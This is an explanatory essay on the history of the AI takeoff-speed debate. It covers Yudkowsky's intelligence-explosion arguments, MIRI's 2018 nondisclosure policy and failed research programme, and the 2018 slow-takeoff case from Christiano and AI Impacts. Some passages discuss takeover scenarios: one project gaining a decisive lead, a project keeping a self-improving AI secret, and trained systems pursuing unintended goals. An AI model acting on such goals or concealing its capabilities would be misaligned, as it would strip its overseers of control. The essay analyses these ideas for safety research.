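# MIRI's undisclosed research after 2018 and the fading of fast-takeoff views in AI safety

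## Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and MIRI's position in 2017

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who work on AI safety have long argued about how abrupt that period will be. Some expect a fast takeoff, which lasts hours to months, with little warning from earlier systems. Others expect a slow takeoff, in which weaker systems already have large effects on the world before the most powerful ones exist. Even a slow takeoff could remake the world economy within a few years, which is very fast by historical standards.

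In 2017 the best-known advocates of the fast-takeoff view worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By 2021 slow takeoff was the usual working assumption in AI safety, and MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research in the meantime. Judging whether MIRI's decision to stop publishing was connected to this change requires understanding what the two sides disagreed about, and the terms "fast" and "slow" leave out much of the disagreement.

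### Three questions in one word

Takeoff scenarios differ in three separate ways. The first is speed, meaning how many hours, months or years the takeoff lasts. The second is continuity. A takeoff is discontinuous when a new system leaps far past its predecessors, and continuous (or gradual) when each system is only somewhat better than the last. The third is locality. In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world; otherwise many projects advance more or less together.

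People tend to answer all three questions at once, but the answers can differ. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year it climbs from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it climbs from 66 to 200. The right graph would show a steady rate of growth throughout, but people without it would see decades of AIs that seemed like toys, then a year of upheaval.

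On the same curve, whether the takeoff is local depends on how far the nearest rival is behind the leader. If the rival is one month behind, the leader stays only about 10 percent ahead. With a one-year lead, the leader reaches 200 while the rival is still at 66, and one project may dominate without any discontinuity. So a person can believe that progress is continuous and still expect to have almost no time to react.

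Writers also define the labels differently, which makes old statements hard to compare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used "slow" only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, the researcher who became the main advocate of slow takeoff, used it to mean that economic output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Much of what Christiano called slow would count as "moderate" under Bostrom's definitions.

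### The 2008 debate and the core argument

The idea behind fast takeoff is older than MIRI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better machine, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The modern argument over its speed took shape in November and December 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became MIRI, debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, collects the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sound of an AI taking off.

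Yudkowsky's core argument is that an AI good at AI research can improve itself, whereas human brains have stayed much the same while improving everything around them. He compared this to interest on a bond. If the holder spends the interest, the total earned grows linearly, *y = mt*. If the holder reinvests it, growth follows *dy/dt = my*, whose solution is the exponential *y = e^(mt)*. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanging brains behind it, so using the gains to improve the brain as well should produce even faster growth. Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop would either peter out, because each improvement did too little to make the next one possible, or run away. Progress at a pace people could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which would be a strange coincidence.

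The comparison of humans with chimpanzees supports a part of the case for fast takeoff that doesn't depend on AI self-improvement. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA (the figure Yudkowsky used) and have brains of broadly similar anatomy, though the human brain is about four times larger, yet only humans build reactors. Yudkowsky took this as a hint of a threshold in general intelligence, where a few last changes turn a mediocre design into an enormously capable one. He called it "only a light suggestion" because the species had been separate long enough for many adaptations to accumulate.

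In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) drew a firmer conclusion from the same history. Evolution does not seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. Yudkowsky concluded that returns on better brain design had not collapsed before the human level, and knew of no reason for them to collapse just above it.

That report also explains why the process might be quick in clock time. Its illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. What matters in a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, a manageable pace, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same *k* from the prompt neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.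 Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI in the same way:

- With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With *k* well above 1 and a short cycle of reinvestment, there is an explosion. The cycle could be short because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

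Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help the team build better tools, a close historical parallel to a self-improving project. The team lost most of its funding within a few years and never gained a dominant position. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Hanson also concluded that so many effects dampen feedback loops in a real economy that the overall result is ordinary exponential growth. In Hanson's reading of history, the transitions to farming and industry also left the winners less far ahead than earlier transitions had, because knowledge leaked.

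Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved Engelbart's brain. On whether improvements would leak to other systems, he pointed to the AI programs of the day, which differed so much in design that they could hardly share what they had learned. An improvement that one system made to itself would probably stay within that system, as would the further improvements that built on it. This is the argument for a local takeoff, and it is logically separate from the argument for a fast one.

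The equation alone doesn't show that takeoff would be fast. A reader commenting on the original post, *Hard takeoff* (2008), pointed out that *m* can take any value, so exponential growth can be as slow as that of a savings account. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff while also holding that no mathematics would predict the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing where the object will go. He argued that people would find only a narrow range of speeds manageable, and that most possible speeds lie outside it. This reply is reasonable if we know almost nothing about *m*, but Hanson thought we could learn something about it from economic history. Nobody in 2008 had a measurement that could decide between them, and in 2013 Yudkowsky still described the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence as an open problem.

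### How fast did they mean?

Even careful readers understood Yudkowsky's prediction differently. Near the end of the debate, Hanson summarized it as an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. Yudkowsky objected that it might take some number of years to bring an AI to the critical point, with the steep rise coming afterwards. The next day he added that a takeoff of two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep a secret for two years. By 2013 the stated range for the self-improving phase had widened to "months or years, or days or seconds".

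Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a much larger audience, and readers disagreed about that book as well. *Superintelligence 6*, a post by the researcher Katja Grace for an online reading group, summarises its chapter on speed. Bostrom distinguishes a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries, and models the pace with a simple ratio:

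rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI begins to supply most of the effort itself while recalcitrance stays low, progress accelerates. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff, which could take anywhere from minutes to years, was more likely than a slow one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* instead interprets him as claiming that AI would leap from subhuman to superhuman within days or hours, and calls the idea absurd.

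Some people who followed the argument closely and took the subject seriously already doubted the case for a fast takeoff before MIRI began keeping research private. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace called the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial arguments and did not think it held. A participant in the discussion asked why an AI should suddenly gain so much from cheap hardware, or from reading the whole internet, when its weaker predecessors would already have used both.

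Because people interpreted "fast takeoff" differently, it is harder to count who changed sides. Someone who once expected a takeoff of one week and now expects two years has abandoned what Hanson thought Yudkowsky was claiming, but not what Yudkowsky said his argument required.

### MIRI up to 2017

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that theory, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. For most of the following decade it combined research with outreach, running a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and supporting LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's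 blogging. In 2013 it took the name MIRI, gave up the conference and shifted its focus from outreach towards mathematics, reducing its public role five years before its better-known withdrawal in 2018.

By 2017 Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director and Yudkowsky its most prominent researcher. The organisation was small, and its December fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2017) put the year's budget at about $1.9 million, less than forecast because more researchers had left than planned. It hoped to hire around ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. The appeal described research on decision theory, agents that are part of the world they reason about, and how to delegate safely to another agent. Takeoff speed was part of the background to this research rather than its subject.

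MIRI's staff were nonetheless the fast view's main public advocates, because they had written most of the published arguments for it. Yudkowsky had argued one side of the 2008 debate and written the 2013 report, and MIRI had published both. MIRI had also produced the reading guide that Grace's group used for Bostrom's book. Bostrom was an important voice outside the institute, but his book covered much more than takeoff speed. With so few people writing in its favor, the fast view depended heavily on whether they continued. Most of the writers at MIRI were also fast-takeoff pessimists, meaning that they expected a fast takeoff and thought it would probably end in catastrophe.

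Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much people can learn before mistakes become fatal. In a slow takeoff there are warning signs, researchers can test weaker systems and correct errors, and many companies and governments influence the outcome. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to work the first time, and a single project may determine the outcome. Alexander concludes that the slower a takeoff one expects, the less one should work on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more on steering governments and companies.

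MIRI's strategy in 2017 fitted the fast end of that range. MIRI thought the most plausible route to a good future was for one project to have a technological lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. The project would need tight security, closed research and a lead long enough to spend time on safety. It would then build an aligned system with only the abilities needed to end the period of danger. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met these conditions. It also acknowledged that it had not yet written up much of its thinking on these matters in any detail, and promised to write more soon. Within a year it had instead adopted a policy of keeping most new results internal.

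### Persuasion, turnover or silence

There are three possible explanations for what happened next. The first is that people who expected a fast takeoff changed their minds because of new arguments or evidence, which could include steady improvement from one AI system to the next as well as essays. If so, it should be possible to find people who were already in the field in 2017, changed their minds, and can say why. Their changes of mind should also cluster after particular publications or results.

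Turnover can shift the field's average view without anyone changing their mind, if the field grows and the newcomers already expect a slow takeoff when they join. In that case, people who were in the field in 2017 should hold much the same views in 2021, and the shift should follow the pace of recruitment and the opinions of those who recruited and taught the newcomers.

Or the slow-takeoff view may have won by default, because proponents of fast takeoff stopped arguing for it. If so, we would expect to find that MIRI gave no substantial reply to essays in favour of slow takeoff, that newcomers know the fast-takeoff view mainly from old texts or its opponents' summaries, and that some of them took the missing replies for a concession. We would also expect at least some readers to move back towards the fast-takeoff view once its proponents return to public argument.

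Persuasion, turnover and silence overlap. A newcomer who learns the slow-takeoff view from the only people still writing is an example of both turnover and silence. A veteran may find an essay convincing partly because nobody has answered it. Counting who held which view, and when, can separate persuasion from turnover. Detecting the effect of silence also requires knowing what people had read and how they interpreted the lack of replies.

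## MIRI stops publishing most of its research, and the research stalls

In November 2018 MIRI published a long post by Nate Soares and several colleagues (Soares 2018). It outlined a research programme MIRI had started the year before, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private, and invited software engineers to apply for jobs. Two years later MIRI reported that the programme had mostly failed. Over the same period its staff put little effort into explaining their views to outsiders, only partly because of the new secrecy rule.

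### The research MIRI began in 2017

MIRI's older research programme, Agent Foundations, began in 2014 and continued alongside the new work. It mainly studied agents that are part of the world they reason about, a subject MIRI called "embedded agency". MIRI had found that only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed this work up. The new programme came from separate ideas of Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein. It involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, so MIRI expected that good engineers from many backgrounds could help.

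The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. In gradient descent, a program measures the error in a system's answers, slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The resulting system often works well, but the method doesn't require anyone to understand how, and usually nobody does. MIRI wanted an equally general foundation for optimization that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use than existing methods.

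Soares mentioned two other themes. MIRI hoped to identify parts of cognition that people could understand as thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. It also wanted to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. The post gave no further technical details, and Soares said MIRI would not distribute them anytime soon.

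Soares based his worry about gradient descent on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever passed on genes, but it eventually produced humans, who pursue things that only tended to go along with doing so. That is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, training an AI for a long time towards one goal might produce a system that pursues a different one. Soares thought that existing ideas about "optimization" and "aiming" were too muddled to show how anyone could prevent this.

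MIRI called clearing up such muddles "deconfusion". Soares's example in the post was infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians could not coherently explain what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn this from the work of Georg Cantor and others. Soares also described how the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He wrote that most of MIRI's research was at Faraday's stage, at best.

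Outsiders have few ways to judge this kind of progress. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical use in the work, and he conceded that the case for its importance rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

### Why MIRI kept its results private

Under MIRI's new "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release promised a specific benefit for safety. Soares gave five reasons for the rule, three of which were about saving time: MIRI was in a hurry, its half-finished ideas would be of little use to most other people, and its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to write explanations or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

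The other two reasons had to do with danger. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some safety ideas don't carry this risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which controls rounding errors but doesn't speed up any calculation. By contrast, the people who developed machine learning relied on probability theory, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and he thought that finding out might take a long time.

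Worry about dangerous ideas was also slowing MIRI down. Several researchers, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from new ideas until they had worked out whether they were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues at once, and MIRI would only need to assess the danger before releasing it more widely.

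The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions. The danger depended on when AGI would arrive. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to have much effect on how powerful AI became. But people at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

MIRI expected the rule to have substantial costs, and listed five:

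- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to find out how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

An organisation that shares less of its work can lose influence, because it attracts fewer people who think as it does, gives outside researchers less to build on, and hears fewer of the objections it would need to answer. MIRI planned to make up some of the loss in recruiting, partly through workshops and fellowships. Soares was "not presently very worried" about the loss to outside researchers, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. The list of drawbacks does not include the risk that MIRI's general views about AI would lose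 ground while its staff were busy with other things.

MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the post on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Ben Pace, who helped to run the site, commented that closed-by-default research was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field, but that it made sense for an organisation that cared only about research progress. Donald Hobson argued that many of the people who would eventually make breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that reading MIRI's work was how they learned to think about the subject and found out whether they had the ability for it. Hobson suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. A third commenter, who was planning a dissertation on a neighboring topic, expected it to be frustrating to repeat MIRI's private work without knowing it.

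### Research results and public arguments

The rule applied to results discovered within MIRI. It did not prevent Yudkowsky or Soares from arguing in public about how fast takeoff would be. Doing so would not have required them to reveal much, because the main arguments, such as the comparisons of humans with chimpanzees and of AI with a nuclear reactor, had been in print for years.

Staff still spoke in public under the policy. In its review of the year, *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI (2020) mentioned that researchers Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger had both appeared on a podcast about alignment, and that Shlegeris had given a talk at Stanford on the considerations behind working on AI safety.

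MIRI explained itself less because it had decided to spend its time on other things. Soares wrote that MIRI was not focused on making machine learning researchers take safety more seriously, "nor on any other form of influence, persuasion, or field-building". He encouraged MIRI's researchers to treat exposition as "a secondary priority" and not to worry about making their ideas persuasive or easy to defend. He added in a footnote that senior staff had never been good at explaining what they were doing, but until then had made it a priority to try.

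MIRI's secrecy rule can't explain why one paper by Soares is missing from its publications; the paper seems to have been a low priority. Soares had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. The result came from the older programme, and MIRI had already decided to release it. The 2018 post said the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and explained that Soares was spending little time on writing papers. MIRI's fundraising appeal that winter also described the paper as forthcoming (MIRI, 2018). The list of publications on MIRI's website, which runs to 2025, doesn't include it.

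Results and arguments could not always be separated. Someone who argues that a small change in an AI's design could produce a sudden leap in ability may have to say what kind of change, and MIRI might have considered that too dangerous to publish. The 2018 post did not raise this possibility or discuss takeoff speed, although it did discuss how soon AGI might arrive. However, the rule and the neglect of exposition had a common source, because one of Soares's reasons for the rule was that it freed researchers from pressure to justify themselves to outsiders.

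Soares argued for giving persuasion such a low priority because outreach and field-building already made up, by Soares's estimate, most of the research activity that concern about AGI had inspired, and MIRI's advantage lay elsewhere. Soares also believed that ideas spread quickly once they are coherent. Conversations about AI risk went in circles in 1998, but by 2018 a 14-year-old could skip all that by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By this reasoning, if MIRI made its ideas clear enough, other people would take them up without much effort on its part.

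But the post ended with a different description of how people come to agree with MIRI. Soares wrote that many start out thinking its outlook is weird or silly, and change their minds only after months or years of exposure. If that is typical, gaining new converts depends on a steady supply of people and writing for them to encounter. Soares recommended two of Yudkowsky's books and a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky had written to teach rational thinking, all of which predated the policy.

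### Spending rises and publications fall

MIRI grew quickly while publishing less. In the table below, the spending figures for 2017 and 2018 come from MIRI's 2018 appeal, the 2019 figure from its 2019 appeal (MIRI (2019)), and the 2020 figure from *2020 Updates and Strategy*. The 2017 figure is slightly higher than the $1.9 million MIRI estimated at the time. The paper counts come from MIRI's publication list.

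| Year | Spending | Papers on MIRI's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | 7 |
| 2018 | about $3.5 million | 2 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | 3 |
| 2020 | slightly over $7.4 million | 1 |

MIRI listed 12 papers for 2016, so the decline had begun before it announced the policy. It listed two more for 2021 and then none until 2024, the year it changed its strategy. These counts are crude because they leave out blog and forum posts, where MIRI's researchers did much of their public writing, and include some papers whose main authors worked elsewhere.

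MIRI's publication list includes several papers on the intelligence explosion under 2013, including Yudkowsky's report on its microeconomics. No later title on the list is about takeoff speed, even after MIRI's budget tripled. MIRI had therefore stopped writing formal papers on the subject when it turned towards mathematics, five years before the nondisclosure rule. Any loss of public argument about takeoff after 2018 must have been in blogs, forums and conversation, where the 2008 debate had also taken place.

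The work that stayed public was mostly about the nature of agents and the ways in which training can go wrong:

- *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, set out the main problems of the Agent Foundations programme. One of them is that parts of an agent may work at cross purposes.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, developed the worry behind Soares's comparison with evolution. It asked when training would produce a system that is itself an optimizer, with a goal different from the one its makers trained it for.
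- Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames was a mathematical framework for agency. Most models assume from the outset that there is an agent and an environment with a fixed boundary between them. Garrabrant treated that boundary as something that depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation.
- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, described how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.
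- Hubinger's *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* compared the leading plans for aligning systems built with existing methods. It asked both whether each plan would be safe and whether the result could compete with less careful alternatives.

All of this would be relevant in a fast takeoff, but someone who expected a slow one could accept every result without changing their mind. *Risks from Learned Optimization* started a good deal of discussion outside MIRI, so the organisation could still influence the field, but its influence in these years was on subjects other than takeoff. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers couldn't use it to infer what the staff thought about takeoff.

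MIRI's staff knew that the takeoff debate was continuing. In its December 2020 newsletter, MIRI (2020) linked to an essay in which Richard Ngo, a researcher outside the institute, responded to one of Christiano's arguments against a hard takeoff. The link appeared among the news from elsewhere, below the updates on MIRI's own work. Christiano's main essay on the subject was almost three years old by then.

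The policy may also have reduced donations to MIRI. Its appeal at the end of 2019 raised $601,120 towards a goal of $1 million, compared with $947,000 in the 2018 appeal and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) listed eight possible causes of the drop, including the price of cryptocurrency, a change in US tax law and the nondisclosure policy, and did not try to rank them. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or couldn't evaluate the organisation without more published research.

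As MIRI noted, those complaints had also featured prominently in a 2019 review of alignment research, part of an annual series that compared AI safety organisations for donors. The reviewer accepted that some research might have to be secret, and said that MIRI had been generous with its time. But one would also expect silence if MIRI had produced nothing worth publishing, or if its researchers simply enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. The reviewer added that hiding the best work could make the whole field look unproductive and discourage people from joining it. When the programme failed, the reviewer's opinion of MIRI hardly changed, because the reviewer had given it little credit for the secret research.

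A few large supporters allowed MIRI to carry on despite such doubts. Of the roughly $6.4 million it had received in 2020 by its December update, $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was also a major funder of other AI safety groups. Soares had already said in 2018 that the policy was workable partly because money was less of a constraint than it used to be. With large supporters, MIRI also had less need to persuade many small donors that its view of AI was right.

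### The programme fails

Soares's first public report on the research, quoted in MIRI's 2019 appeal, was cautiously hopeful. Soares said that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and described noticing that a single branch of mathematics, order theory, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. The researchers had spent more time than Soares had hoped clearing up their own confusions, but Soares predicted results they would be more excited about "before too long". MIRI planned to hire around ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

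A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, which MIRI released in December, Soares said that MIRI's main approach, an attempt to find new foundations for AI, had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure why, but said that MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been flawed. The work had also been moving too slowly for the time Soares thought was left before AGI.

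Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of the research, and others moved on to different experiments. The leadership began looking for a new plan and considered housing several unrelated lines of research, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying over some of the old ideas in another form. MIRI spent more than the $6.8 million it had forecast for the year, largely because it had moved staff to more rural areas and taken other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

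It is hard to say whether secrecy contributed to the failure. MIRI predicted in 2018 that the policy would speed up its research considerably but reduce useful criticism from outside, and both could have happened. Soares did not mention nondisclosure among the possible causes, and outsiders could not check Soares's account because MIRI had not published the work.

MIRI's failure to build an alternative to gradient descent was not evidence about takeoff speed either. A fast takeoff could still begin from systems trained by gradient descent, and it would be more dangerous without a safer alternative. Nothing in the update suggested that MIRI's leaders had come to expect a slower takeoff.

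The failure did undermine MIRI's reason for neglecting exposition, though. Soares had expected private research to produce ideas so clear that they would spread almost by themselves. After three years the programme had produced no such ideas, and MIRI had done little to argue for the views it already held. The December update said that the research leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals and that its next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. It did not explain why, so a newcomer would have had to go back to much older writing to find out what part takeoff speed played in MIRI's disagreement with most of the field.

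## The 2018 case for slow takeoff that MIRI left unanswered

In February 2018, nine months before MIRI announced its nondisclosure rule, two detailed challenges to fast takeoff appeared within a day of each other. Paul Christiano published the essay *Takeoff speeds*, and AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which reviewed eleven arguments for sudden progress. MIRI responded within a week with a few paragraphs and said it hoped to write more, but its researchers did not publish a full reply until late 2021.

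### Christiano's definition

Christiano thought the main disagreement was about what would happen before a superintelligent AI existed. He described the fast view as holding that weaker systems might have significant effects, but nothing compared with the first true AGI, whose makers would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano expected the weaker systems to transform the world first, so that the most powerful AI would arrive when "crazy stuff is already happening". In this sense, AI has a larger effect sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

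Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling starts. In their later discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote the wording as "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles". One reader at first missed the word "complete" and thought the prediction was true by definition, because if output doubles in one year and did not shrink in the three years before, it has at least doubled over those four years.

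A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows at roughly 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years. So the "slow" scenario includes several years of growth about six times as fast as today's, followed by even faster growth. Christiano expected this period to make AI's importance obvious and to give researchers and policymakers some time to experiment and respond. But he warned that it would last only a few years and that people could easily fail to use it well unless they prepared in advance.

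Christiano's test measures economic output, which depends on more than AI. Regulation or slow adoption could hold output down while AI systems improved steadily, and a catastrophe could come before either a four-year or a one-year doubling of output. Progress in AI could therefore be quite gradual and still fail the test. Yudkowsky emphasized this in 2021.

### The main argument and the replies to objections

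Christiano's positive case for slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The first step is hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about the second. A slightly worse system could be far less useful, just as a bridge that reaches 95 percent of the way across a river carries no traffic. The argument also needs the worse system to come years earlier, because a gap of a few weeks would leave no time for a four-year doubling. Christiano had an economic reason to expect a longer gap. If it is worth raising some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth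 raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could "merely" transform it, and collecting enormous profits in the meantime. Investors looking for such opportunities would therefore fund less powerful systems first. This reasoning holds if half the money buys something commercially useful, which is close to what the two sides disagreed about.

Most of the essay replies to arguments for fast takeoff. Christiano thought the best of them was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. If evolution had been selecting mainly for the ability to make technology, he wrote, our success would suggest that tripling the size of a brain, with a little fine-tuning, can radically expand its power. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction in each generation. Our ability to do science was close to an accidental side effect, and traits that aren't being optimized can change very quickly.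 AI developers will optimize for usefulness directly, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would be nothing like a chimpanzee, because its designers would have made it as useful as they could.

A commenter offered a version of the comparison that is harder to answer. An average person's brain is roughly the same size as that of the mathematician John von Neumann, but von Neumann was far better at producing technology. Christiano said that the same reply applied but was "a bit weaker" here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. Even if the reply is right, it shows only that the jump in human evolution need not happen again with AI, and gives no independent reason to think that it won't.

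Christiano dealt with the other arguments more briefly:

- AGI might depend on a single missing insight, or "secret sauce". Christiano thought that this was historically uncommon, and that past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked supporters of fast takeoff for the historical examples that they found most convincing.
- An AI might suddenly become far more capable when it becomes general enough to learn anything, given enough time. Christiano replied that if such generality is valuable, designers will sacrifice speed or cost to get it early, so the first systems to have it will be weak.
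- An AI might improve itself. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that was great at it.
- Powerful AI might spread through the economy much faster than today's AI does. Christiano expected systems of intermediate power to spread at an intermediate speed.
- Understanding might "click", so that a system goes from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything. Christiano said that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it.

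Several of these replies reapply the main argument, so they are only as strong as it is. The reply about self-improvement is especially vulnerable to Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, in which a tiny difference in design separates a fizzle from an explosion. A mediocre self-improver may well come first, but it could precede a good one by five years or by five days.

Christiano treated the question as open. In a short LessWrong post accompanying the essay, he wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him, and that he suspected his list omitted the core arguments for fast takeoff or stated them badly. He told a commenter that he had written the post partly to draw out a version of the fast view that made sense to him, so MIRI had an explicit invitation to reply. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three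 chance several years later.

### AI Impacts on sudden progress

Katja Grace, who led the work at AI Impacts, published an accompanying blog post, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), on the same day as Christiano's essay. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she said the group had tried to list every argument it had heard for a sudden jump, along with the counterarguments it could think of. She said other people had mentioned finding the list particularly useful.

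AI Impacts measured discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate. Computer chess records, for example, jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare on any measure that people were trying to improve. The group had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It excluded a measure's first rise from zero, since every new product produces one. It concluded that we should expect a large jump near AGI only if there is some special reason to think AGI differs from other technologies.

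The group then looked for such a reason. Some people argue that once one AGI exists, its owners can copy it onto a vast number of computers. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces a slightly worse one on each, so copying makes an existing jump larger but can't create one.

Another argument is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold where its value jumps, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 meters per second. If current guns manage only 100, manufacturers will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on making one that passes the threshold. Bullet speed may then jump, but value for money does not jump much, because the better gun costs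 so much more. The group thought that nuclear weapons fitted this pattern, since they were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. It admitted that its argument was theoretical and that it did not know how well the evidence supported it.

AI Impacts responded to the intelligence explosion argument by observing that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world. It knew of no strong reason to expect an exception here, but thought there were probably candidates, since so many people had discussed the topic. Yudkowsky's 2013 report was one candidate. The group said it would find the argument strong if someone produced a quantitative model in which the feedback led to very fast growth. Nearly every entry on its list ended with a description of the evidence that would change its mind, so critics knew what kind of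 reply might persuade it.

Christiano's claim is mainly about speed, while Grace's is about continuity. AI Impacts acknowledged that an intelligence explosion might contain no strict discontinuity and still look like one to the people living through it. But in later discussions, people usually treated the two pieces as a single case for slow takeoff.

AI Impacts revised its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) in May 2020. The new version still reported no compelling argument for a large jump, and still called the matter an open question on which many thinkers disagreed.

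### MIRI's comments of March 2018

MIRI first responded on March 1, 2018, when Rob Bensinger posted *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* on LessWrong. Bensinger warned that the post was not a proper response to either piece. It consisted mainly of Yudkowsky's first reactions to Grace, posted on Twitter, and some remarks Soares had made in a recent conversation about something else.

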